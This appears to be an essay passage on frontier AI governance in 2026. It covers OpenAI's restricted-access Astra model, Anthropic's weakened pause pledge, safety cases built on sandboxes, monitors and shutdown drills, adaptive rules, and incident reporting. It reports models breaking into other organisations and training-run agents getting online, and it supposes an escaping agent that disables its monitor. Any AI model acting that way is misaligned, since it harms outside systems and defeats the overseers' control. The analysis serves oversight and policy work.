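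OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence in August 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1 it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

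Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its commitments when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, effective February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. There is a reasonable argument for this exception, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a company that is level with its rivals is under the most pressure to cut corners, so the exception applies when the pledge would have mattered most. Anthropic paused that summer only after its models had broken into other organisations, whereas the old pledge was meant to make it stop beforehand.

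### Staged access and safety cases

Limiting Astra's full abilities to a few testers is a form of staged access, which resembles a staged release but also gives different people different abilities. This is a fairly direct answer to Collingridge, because the developer gains experience while it can still withdraw the model. But each group comes to depend on the access it has. If a security company builds its whole service on the model, withdrawing access after a year could leave its customers unprotected, so the developer will hesitate to do it. The developer could reduce this problem by telling each group at the start what would end its access, and by requiring the security company to keep a working alternative.

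For a training run that could go badly wrong, a developer can instead write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Suppose a company wants to train a model on hacking tasks. Its main claim is that the run will not harm any outside system. It supports this by claiming that the sandbox will hold, that a monitor will notice any escape, and that the shutdown will work. The evidence might come from a team's attempts to break out of the sandbox, planted incidents that test the monitor, and unannounced shutdown drills.

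If the sandbox has a 5% chance of failing during the run, and the monitor and the shutdown each have a 10% chance of failing when needed, the chance of an escape that nobody stops is

0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.0095,

or just under 1%. This assumes that the failures are independent. If any agent clever enough to escape could also disable the monitor, the chance would be 5%. A good reviewer would spend more time on that assumption than on the three percentages.

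Writing the claims down also shows people which observation should cancel the argument. If OpenAI had justified its runs with a written claim that no agent could get online, the team that noticed some of the trouble in May 2026 would have had grounds to stop the runs. The same reasoning limits how long a safety case can last, because an argument about one model is not evidence about its successor. A company that kept the document and changed the model would be making the same mistake as the hospital department that trusts an old procedure with new instruments.

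Reviewers of a safety case can't check for hazards nobody has thought of, and the people who write the case usually want the run to go ahead. Safety cases are therefore strongest where experts can list most of the ways a system can fail, as with a sandbox. They are much weaker for claims such as "this model will not manipulate its users", where the failures depend on what millions of users do.

### Lessons from student dropouts

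Paz, who criticised fixed risk categories, looks for better ways to regulate AI in the December 2025 paper *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*. He applies what he learned from studying why engineering students drop out of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. Tutoring, early warnings and financial aid had worked less well than hoped there, and students with similar backgrounds had very different results.

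Paz mapped which courses students must pass before they can take others. The longest chain had 14 courses, so a student who failed one early could lose several semesters. Students who fell too far behind also lost their full enrolment rights, and their risk of dropping out jumped by more than their marks could explain, which suggests that the rule itself did harm. High inflation and long teachers' strikes together did more damage than their separate effects added up. In a simulation, higher pass rates and looser enrolment rules helped only modestly unless the university also shortened the chains. Some combinations of changes kept struggling students enrolled longer without reducing the number who dropped out.

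Early versions of Paz's model predicted dropout impressively because they used information that the university would not have had when it needed to decide. Once he removed that information, the predictions got worse, but people could act on them. A capability threshold for AI also has to rely on information available at the time of the decision. If regulators can measure a harm only after release, they can't use that measurement to decide whether to allow the release.

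Paz adds built-in review dates to the simulations and outcome checks he had already proposed for AI rules. The evidence that this would work for AI is thin. It comes from a single university, his summary describes the effects as substantial or modest without giving their sizes, and nobody has put his AI framework into practice. He acknowledges that he invented the method he is recommending and might overrate it. He also notes that universities can often reverse a bad policy, while mistakes in AI regulation could harm whole populations. This difference supports his argument for simulation, but it also weakens his analogy between universities and AI regulation, because his simulation needed years of records on real students before it was useful.

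### Rules that arrive late or grow weaker

Adaptive rules may adapt too slowly. If a harm doubles every quarter and a legislature takes two years to change a law, the harm will be 256 times as large by the time the law changes. Regulators can avoid some of this delay by writing the response into the rule. For example, a rule could automatically stop a developer from adding customers if serious incidents doubled between two quarterly reports, until the regulator lifted the limit. Kolt and colleagues may be too relaxed about rules that don't specify any trigger, since a few automatic triggers would still leave officials free to respond to everything else.

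Automatic triggers depend on developers reporting incidents honestly. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that frontier developers' duty to report incidents depends on one definition, whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. Regulators can't count incidents they never hear about, so fixing that definition could do more good than a better-designed threshold.

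Governments also need people who can read the reports. *Radical Optionality* argues that building this capacity takes so long that governments that wait for the uncertainty to clear may run out of time. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, similarly looks for a path between leaving developers alone and making them prove that their systems are safe. Hiring and training inspectors is one of the few early actions that clearly fit the additive column. It doesn't delay any products, and its cost is limited if the danger turns out to be small.

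The harder objection is that competition will weaken the rules. Anthropic's revised policy and the history of American regulation are both good evidence for this. Kolt and colleagues list President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the frameworks that can adapt, because a president can change such an order at any time. That also makes such orders easy to remove, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

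Regulators can make tightening quick and loosening slow, for example by requiring anyone who wants to relax a limit to publish the evidence first. Paz's proposal for sunset clauses, under which rules need regular renewal, would do the opposite if a rule lapsed whenever nobody renewed it. Fixed review dates without automatic expiry would keep most of the benefit of sunset clauses, but outdated rules would last longer, and they would burden small companies most.

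This doesn't help if the competitors are in different countries. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that rivalry between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill. The US has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. The deadlock has since eased slightly. In September 2026 the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), though neither involves inspections.

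Competition weakens a commitment more when keeping it would put a company further behind its rivals. A company loses little by reporting incidents, running shutdown drills or writing a safety case, and rivals can learn from what it publishes. But it can lose its lead by stopping a large training run, and players in the racing experiment tended to copy a rival's last unsafe move. A company can reasonably promise measures that set it back little, even if its rivals don't. It will probably keep a promise that could lose it the lead only if its main rivals are bound by the same rule, which is a reason to agree on that rule before any of them has a model over the threshold.
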